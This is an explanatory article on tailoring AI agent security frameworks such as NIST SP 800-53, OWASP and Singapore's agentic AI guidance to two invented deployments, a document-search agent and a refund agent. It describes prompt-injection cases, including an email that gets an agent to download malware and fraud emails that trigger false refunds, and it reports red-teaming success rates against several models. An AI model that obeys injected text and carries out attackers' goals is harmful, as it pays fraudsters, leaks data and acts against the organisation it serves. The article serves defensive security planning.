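# Tailoring AI agent security frameworks to specific deployments

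## What general agent security frameworks contain and what they leave open

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. While a chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, an agent can look up her order, decide that she is owed a refund and issue it. This ability to act makes agents useful, but it also makes them hard to secure, because they hold real permissions and act on text that strangers may have written.

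Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published frameworks, which are general sets of risks, controls or practices meant for many organisations. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Some frameworks deal specifically with agents, while others are older and cover any AI system or any computer system. Because the same framework has to suit both a bank and a web shop, each leaves many decisions to the reader. In security, tailoring means making those decisions for one deployment by selecting, dropping, replacing or adding controls and setting their values. A deployment is one agent system in use in one organisation, with its own tools, data, users and purpose.

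### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent. The model is a language model that processes text and selects the next step. Instructions, written in ordinary language, define the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can search a database, write a file or make a payment. Planning is the model's trained ability to set out a series of steps. Protocols are the standard formats in which agents communicate with tools and with each other. The last two components are for safety. Controls include access limits, automatic filters on behaviour (guardrails) and requirements for human approval. Logging records what the agent did.

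These parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions, the user's request and anything relevant from memory as one long text, and replies with a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads again in full. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

The loop also explains the best-known attack on agents, prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in an email, file or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The employer's orders and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which to obey. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national agencies co-wrote, describes a phishing email that tricks a mail-reading agent into downloading malware. The agencies recommend filtering and checking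 everything that enters the agent, but claim only that such measures "partially mitigate" the common risks.

How much damage a successful injection can do depends largely on the agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and its permissions on them allow. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with two versions of a software engineering agent. One can search and read any file it likes but can't change any, so it has considerable autonomy and a small action-space. The other can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's consent at each step, so it has a larger action-space and less autonomy. A step where the agent must wait for consent is an approval point.

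### Two invented agents

The document agent answers employees' questions from a mid-sized company's internal files. It can search the company's file store and open files, but it cannot change, delete or send anything. The store holds handbooks, project papers and meeting notes, but also salary tables and draft contracts that most employees have no right to see. Only employees use the agent. Its worst plausible error is disclosing confidential information. For example, someone in sales might ask about next year's budget and get an answer that draws on a confidential list of planned redundancies. Wrong answers are also a nuisance, but an employee can usually check them against the file.

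The refund agent works for an online shop. It reads the customer-service mailbox, looks up orders in the sales database and pays refunds through the shop's payment system. The payment system, not the agent, sends customers a standard notice. The agent sees names, addresses and order histories. A small customer-service team looks after it, but its tasks come from customers, which in practice means anyone with an email address. Its worst plausible error is to mistake text in a fraudster's email for an instruction and pay a refund that the shop does not owe and would find hard to recover. It could then repeat the error for every variant of that email the fraudster sends.

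### What the frameworks offer

The frameworks available at the end of 2026 differ mainly in what they provide. The simplest kind lists things that go wrong. One example is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an open software security community best known for its ranked lists of weaknesses. OWASP (2025) released the list on 9 December 2025 and presents it as a starting point for reducing risk, developed with help from more than 100 experts. The ten risks, in order, are goal hijack (the usual aim of a prompt injection), tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, people's misplaced trust in an agent's explanations, and rogue agents.

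Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten risks they list are not theoretical. In their announcement, they cite a real incident for six of the ten. They cite none for insecure messages between agents or for cascading failures, so the announcement's evidence is weaker for risks that involve several connected systems. The list is voluntary and includes mitigations, but readers still have to work out which of the ten risks apply to a particular agent. OWASP (2026) has since accepted the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to move the project's advice towards rules that software enforces while an agent runs.

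A catalogue of controls starts from the measures instead. The standard example is SP 800-53, published by the US standards institute NIST. It lists many hundreds of numbered security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies must apply it to their own systems, and anyone else can choose to use it. The current fifth revision first appeared in 2020, before AI agents were in general use, so it covers accounts, permissions and logs in general terms. Through a project called COSAiS, NIST is adding overlays for AI, which are sets of controls already tailored to a type of system.

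NIST called that project COSAiS until October 2026. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal bodies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and the order imposes no obligations on private parties. Agencies need not change regulations, contracts or other historical documents, so both terms are in use.

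Besides technical measures, governance guides cover who in the organisation makes decisions, who is accountable for mistakes and what users need to know. Singapore's framework, now at version 1.5 (20 May 2026, updated 5 June), has four parts, which say that an organisation should assess and limit risks before it builds anything, make named people accountable, put technical controls and tests in place, and equip users to do their share. IMDA, the Singapore agency behind the framework, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It revised the text after feedback from more than 60 companies, several of which contributed case studies. The framework is guidance, not law. Its description of an agent's components draws on the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech, another Singapore agency. The ARC Framework covers how to choose risks in more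 detail.

The six-agency guidance is more cautious. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 1 May 2026 with two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. One of its main demands, as CISA (2026) summarised it, is never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance sorts risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and the difficulty of establishing who or what caused an action. The recommendations follow an agent's life from design to operation, and an appendix sets out ordinary security measures that should be in place before any agent is deployed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic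 AI Systems* (2026) counts over 100 recommendations in 30 pages and notes that none is legally binding, though they may shape what regulators come to expect.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, but certification is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not establish that a particular agent is safe. According to Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, the standard implies that an organisation should formally register each agent, review it periodically, retire it when it is no longer needed, and be able to trace every meaningful action to a specific identity. The article pairs the standard with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide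 under which organisations reassess risk continuously.

An organisation can usually use several of these frameworks together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to OWASP for lists of threats and to NIST for network architecture, and OWASP now offers a crosswalk from its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. But combining the frameworks does not supply the values they leave open.

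### What the reader has to fill in

Some provisions are complete as written. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval and must not delegate that decision to the agent. They also say agents should be isolated in environments with no write access to logs. Both rules apply unchanged to the two agents above.

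On access, IMDA asks organisations to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access" that the task requires, a principle known as least privilege. It adds that a coding assistant may not need a broad web search tool if it already has the latest software documentation. The principle partly settles what the refund agent should have access to. The agent has to see the order in dispute and has no use for the staff directory, but whether it needs the customer's whole order history depends on whether the shop wants it to spot people who claim refunds every month. The principle is harder to apply to the document agent, whose task is to answer staff questions. Almost any company file could answer some question, so the minimum for the task could be almost everything. Least privilege doesn't set a definite limit here until somebody narrows the task or ties the agent's access to that of the employee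 who is asking.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to log changes of identity and privilege and to "audit regularly for drift, impersonation or misconfiguration", but they do not specify how often. A quarterly review might be enough for the document agent, whose permissions rarely change, but a fraudster could empty the shop's refund budget through the refund agent within a quarter. SP 800-53's control on reviewing audit records explicitly includes a blank for the organisation to enter a frequency. The frequency a company chooses can still be ambiguous. Dayos, an automation firm whose IT-support agent IMDA describes, has a reviewer check a sample of the agent's fully automatic decisions "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

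The refund agent's owner would most want clear guidance on approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A refund of €15 is not obviously comparable to these. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the refund agent, which pays out money and reads personal data, and probably the document agent too, because of the salary tables. Yet the same guidance prescribes extra approvals for "high stakes actions", which would have little purpose if agents were never involved in such actions. It doesn't define "low-risk", so organisations have to decide what the term covers before they can follow the advice.

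IMDA's framework is more accommodating. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but elsewhere describes a looser arrangement in which the agent asks only before "making a payment above a predefined amount". The customer-service team would confirm every refund under the stricter arrangement, but might confirm only a handful a week under the looser one. The framework doesn't specify which arrangement suits the refund agent, or what the amount should be. A shop that sells phone cases would probably set a lower amount than one that sells pianos.

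## Why the same controls protect different deployments unequally

The general argument for tailoring controls is that the same mistake does more harm in some deployments than in others, as the example of the phone-case and piano shops shows.

The amount of harm depends on the agent's action-space, what it reads, who can reach it, and whether its mistakes can be reversed. Confidential material can leak, and text from outside can carry an injection. A few hundred employees, who can be identified and fired, are a smaller threat than everyone with an email address. Some mistakes, such as wrongly renaming a file, are easy to reverse, but money sent to a fraudster is usually gone.

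These conditions compound one another. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 safety report on its Claude Opus 5 model that prompt injection is especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The refund agent can do both. The document agent reads more sensitive material but can't send it anywhere, so an injection in a project paper could at worst corrupt an answer to an employee. If that answer contains the salary table, the disclosure is no more reversible than a false refund, but it reaches only one employee at a time and nobody outside the company.

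Since deployments differ in all these respects, one list of controls with fixed values will be too strict for some and too weak for others. Suppose a company writes its list with the refund agent in mind and requires a person's approval before an agent uses any tool on personal or confidential data. This is slow but sensible for refunds. The document agent, however, would need approval every time it opens a file, so an answer that should take ten seconds has to wait until an approver is available. The approval also adds little security, because the approver sees a file name and can't quickly tell whether the person asking may read the file. Employees will soon go back to searching by hand, or paste the files into a public chatbot.

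Now suppose the company starts from the document agent. Its list forbids changes to files, restricts answers to files the person asking is allowed to open, and requires a review of permissions every quarter. The refund agent can satisfy this list, because it changes no files, its customers have no accounts in the file store, and its permissions are the ones the shop meant to give it. But it can still pay the same fraudster forty times in an afternoon, because the list doesn't limit the size or number of payments.

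The ARC Framework uses similar reasoning. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which introduced the framework, argues that systems with more capabilities need stricter controls, while low-risk systems should "proceed with a lighter touch".

### Attack tests in different settings

How often attacks succeed also varies with the deployment, though the evidence for this is less clear than the argument about damage. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an early set of tests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025. The tests used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments called Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each trial, the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and encounters data containing an attack while doing it. The attack succeeds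 if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks specifically for this model on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

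Model and environment were the same in both measurements, so the jump from 11% to 81% reflects the attackers' effort and is no evidence that settings differ. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which is a point in favour of common defences. The differences that matter for tailoring appeared between the attackers' goals. CAISI compared five:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
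- downloading and running a malicious script
- passing on a login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. The malicious script had a high success rate and could do great damage. Stealing large amounts of data had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against neglecting it because the damage would be so severe. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. A fraudster can write to the refund agent 25 times for free, whereas an employee who puts 25 poisoned files into the company's store risks having his name recorded on every one.

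None of the five goals was a payment, and CAISI tested only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The shop therefore can't use any of these percentages as an estimate for its own agent.

Far more data came from a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, in 44 simulated deployments and on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes. Direct attacks, written to the agent itself, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks, placed in outside content, succeeded in 27.1%. The direct and indirect rates were 7.8% and 29.8% for leaks of confidential information, and 4.2% and 36.8% for forbidden actions.

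An employee who asks the document agent for something she isn't allowed to see is directly attempting a leak, which was among the less successful combinations of route and violation in the competition. The refund agent is harder to classify because a customer's email is both the request and outside content. The competition did not test both direct requests and outside content on every kind of violation, so the route may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

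Gray Swan AI repeated the exercise with 13 newer models and also required the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools such as shop or finance systems, 3.13% against agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%). The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as the frequency of real attacks.

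Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition and estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report also covers the same models in several settings. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with additional safeguards, for models that reason at length before they act.

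| Model | Coding | Operating a screen | Using a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |

Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but without safeguards it failed eight times as often in a browser. Anthropic has pointed out elsewhere that a browser agent can open pages, fill in forms and download files, which gives an attacker many actions to exploit. But the tests also differed, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. In the coding and screen tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser tests, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts each, and Anthropic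 chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack.

The safeguards in the first two columns are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. With Opus 4.8, they cut successful attacks by about 70% in coding but by less than 30% in on-screen tasks, although the success rates without safeguards were almost the same. Anthropic designs safeguards for each setting, so the probes may differ. Even so, a company that checked off "injection filter" for both uses would have got much less protection for on-screen tasks. The browser tests used a stronger combination that also blocks dangerous tool calls, and it stopped nearly all attacks.

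The program that runs the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated online shop, using two agent programs (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). With GPT-5, attacks through the shop's content succeeded in 41.67% of runs in NanoBrowser and 52.99% in BrowserUse. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse.

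Their most relevant result for the refund agent is that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker's goal resembled the user's task. Attacks that tried to steer the agent towards a different product of the kind the user wanted succeeded in 71% of runs in BrowserUse and 79% in NanoBrowser. For a product of another kind, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. A fraudster who wants a refund is asking the refund agent to do its normal job, so the shop can't count on the request looking out of place. Wang and colleagues covered one kind of shop and tested no defences, so their percentages describe these four combinations, not shopping agents in general.

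Most organisations can't look up comparable figures for the agent they want to use. VentureBeat compared safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic's gave injection results for four settings, OpenAI's and Meta's for one each, and Google's for none.

### The case for a common baseline

A skeptic of tailoring can cite the same evidence. If neither the model nor the program predicts how well an agent will resist attacks, an employee filling in a risk form is unlikely to guess correctly. Attacks also carry over between deployments, so a bank and a web shop hardly need different theories of risk to defend against the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit general weaknesses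 in how models follow instructions. In the 2025 competition, a single attack template made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of the scenarios tested.

Most guidance also recommends starting with least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, a means of stopping it, and a usable log. Layered defences seem to help too. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in which about 98% of active players solved the introductory task but only about 34% solved the final scenario, and it identifies multi-step defences as the bottleneck. Even Khoo and colleagues, who want stricter controls for riskier agents, include a level of "cardinal" controls that every system must adopt. They consider a detailed, customised assessment of each agent unsustainable in the long run.

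A further objection is that organisations can use local judgement to excuse weak controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented organisation that lets an agent handle procurement. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits this access, changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The organisation had tailored the agent's access to its own circumstances, but it did so badly. Under a fixed rule, granting that access would have meant breaking the rule. Where tailoring is allowed, a written reason may be enough, and the person who writes it is often the one who wants the agent running quickly.

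Uniform rules are also easier to check. An auditor or customer can tell whether an agent has its own account without knowing anything about the business. But to judge whether €50 is a sensible limit for refunds made without approval, the auditor has to know what the shop sells, how often customers return it and how much fraud the shop already suffers.

These are good reasons to have a baseline, but some controls leave the company more to decide than others. Separate identities need almost no tailoring. Each agent should have its own account, with keys it shares with nobody. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal shared or unchanging keys and then act under a trusted name. The company has little to decide except how often to change the keys.

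Every agent should also have a stop mechanism, but the requirement doesn't specify how fast it must work or who must be available to use it. If the document agent starts giving strange answers on a Friday evening, few people are using it, and the company can probably wait until somebody from IT is free. If the refund agent starts paying one false €40 refund a minute, an hour's delay costs €2,400, and waiting 60 hours until Monday morning costs €144,000. A stop button that only office staff can reach meets the requirement for both agents, but it doesn't protect the refund agent's company over the weekend.

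Neither deployment should let an agent alter its own log, but the two need to record different things. The shop will want the email, order, amount and payment for every refund. If the other company logs every answer the document agent gives, the log becomes a second collection of confidential text, open to whoever reviews it, so the company may prefer to record who asked and which files the agent opened. Both also have to decide how soon someone reads the log, because it can't help stop ongoing fraud until someone does.

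The two agents differ most in how much least privilege protects them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A similar limit would mostly prevent the document agent's worst error. If the agent can open only what the employee can open, the list of planned redundancies no longer turns up in answers to the sales team. Limiting the refund agent's access achieves less, because its worst error requires only the permission to pay refunds, which it needs to do its job. The shop has to add another control, such as a cap on each refund and on the daily total, and somebody has to choose the amounts.

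## Tailoring a control catalogue step by step

NIST describes a procedure for making such choices in SP 800-53B, the companion to its control catalogue. The procedure starts with a baseline, the set of controls that applies before any adaptation. NIST offers three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. To choose one, an organisation rates how much harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, then uses the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings.

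For the document agent, a leaked salary table would probably rate as moderate, while a wrong answer or a day's outage would rate as low. For the refund agent, false payments and leaked customer addresses are both moderate, and an outage is low because the team can pay refunds by hand. Both agents therefore start from the same moderate baseline even though their main risks differ, so any difference in their controls has to come from tailoring.

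NIST describes six tailoring actions:

| Action | What goes in | What comes out | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate shared controls | Controls that someone else already operates | Fewer controls to build for the agent | Who operates each one, and how it did in its last assessment |
| Apply scoping considerations | The baseline and the facts about the system | A shorter list | The reason for each control left out |
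| Choose compensating controls | Controls that are needed but unworkable as written | Substitutes with comparable protection | Why the original won't work, and how the substitute meets the need |
| Fill in parameters | Controls with blanks | Complete requirements | The values, which become part of the control |
| Supplement the baseline | Risks that the list misses | Additional controls | The risk behind each addition |
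| Specify the implementation | Abstract requirements | Instructions that someone can build and test | The details, next to the unchanged wording |

The records go into the system's security plan, which a responsible official approves. The plan must account for every control in the baseline, including those the organisation dropped. Tailoring is itself a control, PL-11, which Open Security Architecture lists under all three baselines. An organisation that adopts a baseline unchanged without considering its own circumstances therefore fails to meet one of the baseline's requirements.

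### Shared controls and scoping

NIST calls a control "common" when several systems can inherit it. The document agent can inherit the company's staff login, its backups and the locks on its server room. Some controls are hybrid. For example, the shop's cloud provider may store the refund agent's log, while the shop decides which entries count as suspicious.

Inheriting a control saves work, but NIST leaves the system's owner to decide whether the control protects the system well enough. Suppose the shop already has a monitoring service that raises an alarm when an employee logs in at three in the morning or from abroad. The refund agent works at all hours from the same data centre, so it would trigger the alarm every night until someone switched the alarm off. So the shop can inherit the service for its staff but not for the agent.

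Scoping removes controls that have no purpose in the deployment, such as rules for wireless networks in a system that doesn't use them. A system's highest rating sets its overall level, but NIST lets organisations relax a control that supports only availability, such as the one on alternate processing sites (CP-7), if availability itself was rated low. Neither agent needs a second data centre, since employees can search the files themselves and the customer-service team can pay refunds by hand. The organisation still needs a risk assessment that supports the change, and it can't use scoping to drop a control that the law requires.

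The baselines also rest on assumptions, which NIST lists so that organisations can check them. One is that the organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls, though NIST concedes that small businesses may not. Another is that some users are not allowed to access some of the information on a system, which is true of the document agent's file store. But the baselines do not address insider threats, and the document agent's users are all insiders, so the company has to add controls for those threats later, when it supplements the baseline.

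### A control that does not transfer

The moderate baseline includes separation of duties (AC-5), which requires an organisation to identify duties that no one person should combine and to set access rights accordingly. In a shop without an agent, one employee might approve a refund and another might release the payment, so a fraudster would have to deceive both, but the refund agent does both jobs.

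The shop could formally satisfy the control by splitting the work between two agents, one to decide and one to pay. But if both agents read the customer's email and run on the same model, an injection that works on one may well work on the other. Two colleagues can also make the same mistake, but they differ more than two copies of the same software do.

NIST allows a compensating control when the original is technically infeasible, too expensive or harmful to the business. For small organisations that can't separate duties, it suggests more frequent audits, training for the role or stricter staff screening. The last two are designed for human operators, so although the shop can audit the agent more often, it can't use a criminal record check to screen it.

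A better substitute is to give the second duty to ordinary software that never reads the email. The payment system releases a refund only if the order exists, the customer paid for it, the total refunded stays within the purchase price and the money goes back to the card or account it came from. Injected text can still mislead the agent about whether a refund is due, but it can't change these checks. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, states the general rule that model output is never an authorisation signal. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's October 2026 principles similarly separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and that NIST considers guardrails alone insufficient.

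The shop has to record why it couldn't separate the duties as written and how the payment checks give comparable protection. NIST wants organisations to look for a substitute in the catalogue before they invent one, and to assess and accept the risk that comes with it. Here the remaining risk is that a customer who received her parcel can claim she didn't and still pass every check, because the order is real and the refund goes to her own card. A colleague reading the same email might have remembered that she had already reported three missing parcels. The shop therefore also needs the more frequent audits.

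### Filling in AU-6

An organisation-defined parameter is a blank in a control, such as a frequency or a time limit, that the adopting organisation fills in. AU-6, the control on reviewing audit records, has three. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current wording in *Audit and Accountability*. Under AU-6, an organisation must review and analyse its audit records for "inappropriate or unusual activity" and the potential impact of that activity, and report its findings. The organisation defines how often it does the review, which activity counts as inappropriate or unusual, and which people or roles receive the findings. It must also adjust the level of review when credible information shows that the risk has changed.

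These values would suit the two agents:

| Blank | Document agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every Monday | Every morning, including weekends and holidays |
| Inappropriate or unusual activity | Someone outside the personnel department opens a salary or redundancy file; one employee opens far more files than colleagues in the same job; the file store repeatedly refuses the same person; a question comes from the account of someone who has left | A customer claims a third missing parcel within a year; several emails use nearly the same wording; a refund has neither a return nor a delivery complaint behind it; the payment system rejects a refund that the agent tried to pay |
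| People or roles | The information security officer | The head of customer service, or a named deputy, with authority to stop the agent |

How often the shop should review the refund agent depends on how much it could lose between two reviews. Suppose the payment system pays out at most €1,500 in refunds per calendar day. If the shop reviews every Monday morning, a fraudster who starts just after one review and continues until the next can take €12,000, because the gap covers eight dates, including both Mondays. If it reviews every working day, the longest gap runs from Friday morning to Monday morning, which covers four dates and €6,000. With a review every morning, the gap covers two dates and €3,000.

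If the morning review takes 15 minutes, doing it on the 104 weekend days in a year adds 26 hours of work and halves the worst case. A shop with a daily limit of €100 might reasonably decide to wait until Monday. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises the fraud on first sight, which is optimistic if the email is well written. Nobody else is likely to report it, since the only person outside the shop who knows about a false refund is usually the one who received it.

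The document agent has no comparable sum. Once an employee has read the redundancy list, the company can't undo the disclosure, however soon it finds out. The review is still useful because a disclosure usually means that somebody has set a file's permissions wrongly, and more employees may find the file unless somebody corrects the permissions. Salary rounds and redundancy plans take weeks, so a weekly review would normally find the mistake while secrecy still matters. A quarterly review could easily come after the announcement. A daily review would mostly find nothing, and the reviewer would soon start to skim.

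The definitions of unusual activity differ because the agents' worst errors leave different traces. A false refund looks like a normal refund, so a reviewer has to compare it with other emails and earlier claims. Under AU-12, the control on generating audit records, the shop has to log enough information for this comparison. The document agent's misuse shows up in records of who opened which documents.

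Findings about refunds have to reach someone who can stop payments the same morning. That person should not be the one who wrote the agent's instructions, because they might be reviewing the effects of their own mistake. The document agent's log shows which employees have been asking about redundancies or parental leave, so the company has good reason to send findings from that log to one security officer and not to the employees' managers.

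The last part of AU-6 has no blank to fill in, but it still needs a decision in advance. If the shop's payment provider warns of a wave of refund fraud, the head of customer service could start a second review every afternoon. If the supplier of the file-search tool reports a flaw, the security officer could check the document agent's log daily until it is fixed.

Open Security Architecture also lists an enhancement to AU-6, automated process integration, under the moderate and high baselines. An enhancement is an addition that strengthens the basic control. Software should therefore pick out the suspicious records first. Otherwise, a quarter of an hour could not be enough on a busy day.

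### Supplementing and specifying

The company can now add controls for the insider threats that the baseline leaves out. One suitable addition for the document agent is AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use, which NIST assigns only to the high baseline. The company would record that all the agent's users are employees with some legitimate access, so login checks won't stop the most likely culprit.

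The refund agent could use AU-10, on non-repudiation, which is also in the high baseline only. AU-10 requires an organisation to keep irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions. It also leaves the organisation to fill in which actions. FedRAMP sets a broad minimum for cloud services, which includes adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. The shop needs evidence mainly for payment disputes, so it could enter "approving and paying a refund". The evidence would show only that the agent's account paid, not why the model decided to pay.

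It wouldn't show even that much if the agent used shared or borrowed credentials, as Biometric Update notes that agents often do. The shop has to rule this out when it specifies the implementation. AU-10 contains no technical instructions, so the shop might write that the agent has its own account, that its keys expire every day, and that the payment system records the order, amount, email and time of each refund in a log the agent can't write to. This is specific enough for a developer to build and a tester to check. NIST lets organisations put such details in the control statement or in an addendum, but cautions them against changing the control's original language or intent.

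### Overlays and the state of COSIS

Every shop with a refund agent would have to go through the same six actions, and most would reach similar answers on everything except the amounts. An overlay supplies those answers in advance. It can add, change or drop controls, explain how a control applies to a particular technology, and set parameters to values that a whole group of users accepts. NIST asks for a description of the systems and information the overlay was written for, so that readers can tell whether it fits. An adopter may still have to tailor the result, but will have much less left to do. Sharing the work should also save money.

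NIST's project to write overlays for AI is the former COSAiS, now called COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

On 2 December 2026, the project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-AI overlay from January 2026, but no overlay for agents, not even a draft. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, and to work on one use case at a time.

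In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, though it invites other approaches. If the agent overlays keep that assumption, a federal agency could add them to controls it already has. The web shop, which probably has no baseline, would first have to implement one, and that is the larger part of the work. The overlays are voluntary, so the shop could also use individual controls from them.

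Both invented agents seem to fall under the third overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as ones that make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The document agent might equally count as a generative assistant, because it only answers questions. An overlay broad enough for both agents could set a minimum frequency for log reviews, but it could hardly define unusual activity in a way that fits both salary files and missing parcels.

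### Other ways to adapt a general list

The closest thing to a finished overlay for agents comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that maintains 18 widely used security controls, each divided into smaller safeguards. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide*, published on 20 April 2026, applies those controls to the part of a system that plans and uses tools. According to CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, the guide includes strict lists of permitted tools, access checks on every tool call, human approval of high-impact actions and complete records of what the agent does. It also distinguishes between agents that run on a provider's systems, the company's own systems or a local device, because where an agent runs determines who controls its logs and memory.

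NIST's baseline depends on the harm a system could do, while CIS sorts safeguards into implementation groups, which Sander says let teams fit the work to their risk profile and maturity. A small shop with little security experience would naturally start with the lowest group, even if its refund agent needs safeguards from a higher one. Still, the groups make it easier to start. Sander recommends first taking an inventory of models, agents and credentials, because a company can't protect what it doesn't know it has.

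His employer, Astrix Security, was the guide's principal author and sells products for controlling the credentials that agents use. That may explain some of the guide's emphasis on credentials, although NIST's principles for agent identity have a similar emphasis. In July, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet in which teams can assign safeguards to owners and track their progress. A company without a security plan can use it to record its decisions.

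NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less specific. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Profile adds considerations for AI and a proposed priority to each outcome. This can help a company decide what to do first, but *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) notes that the Profile offers recommendations rather than specific requirements. The company would still need a control such as AU-6 to turn "detect" into a specific task.

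The Profile is also unfinished. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, according to *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (Farmer, 2026). The roadmap that NIST (2026) presented in May includes an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

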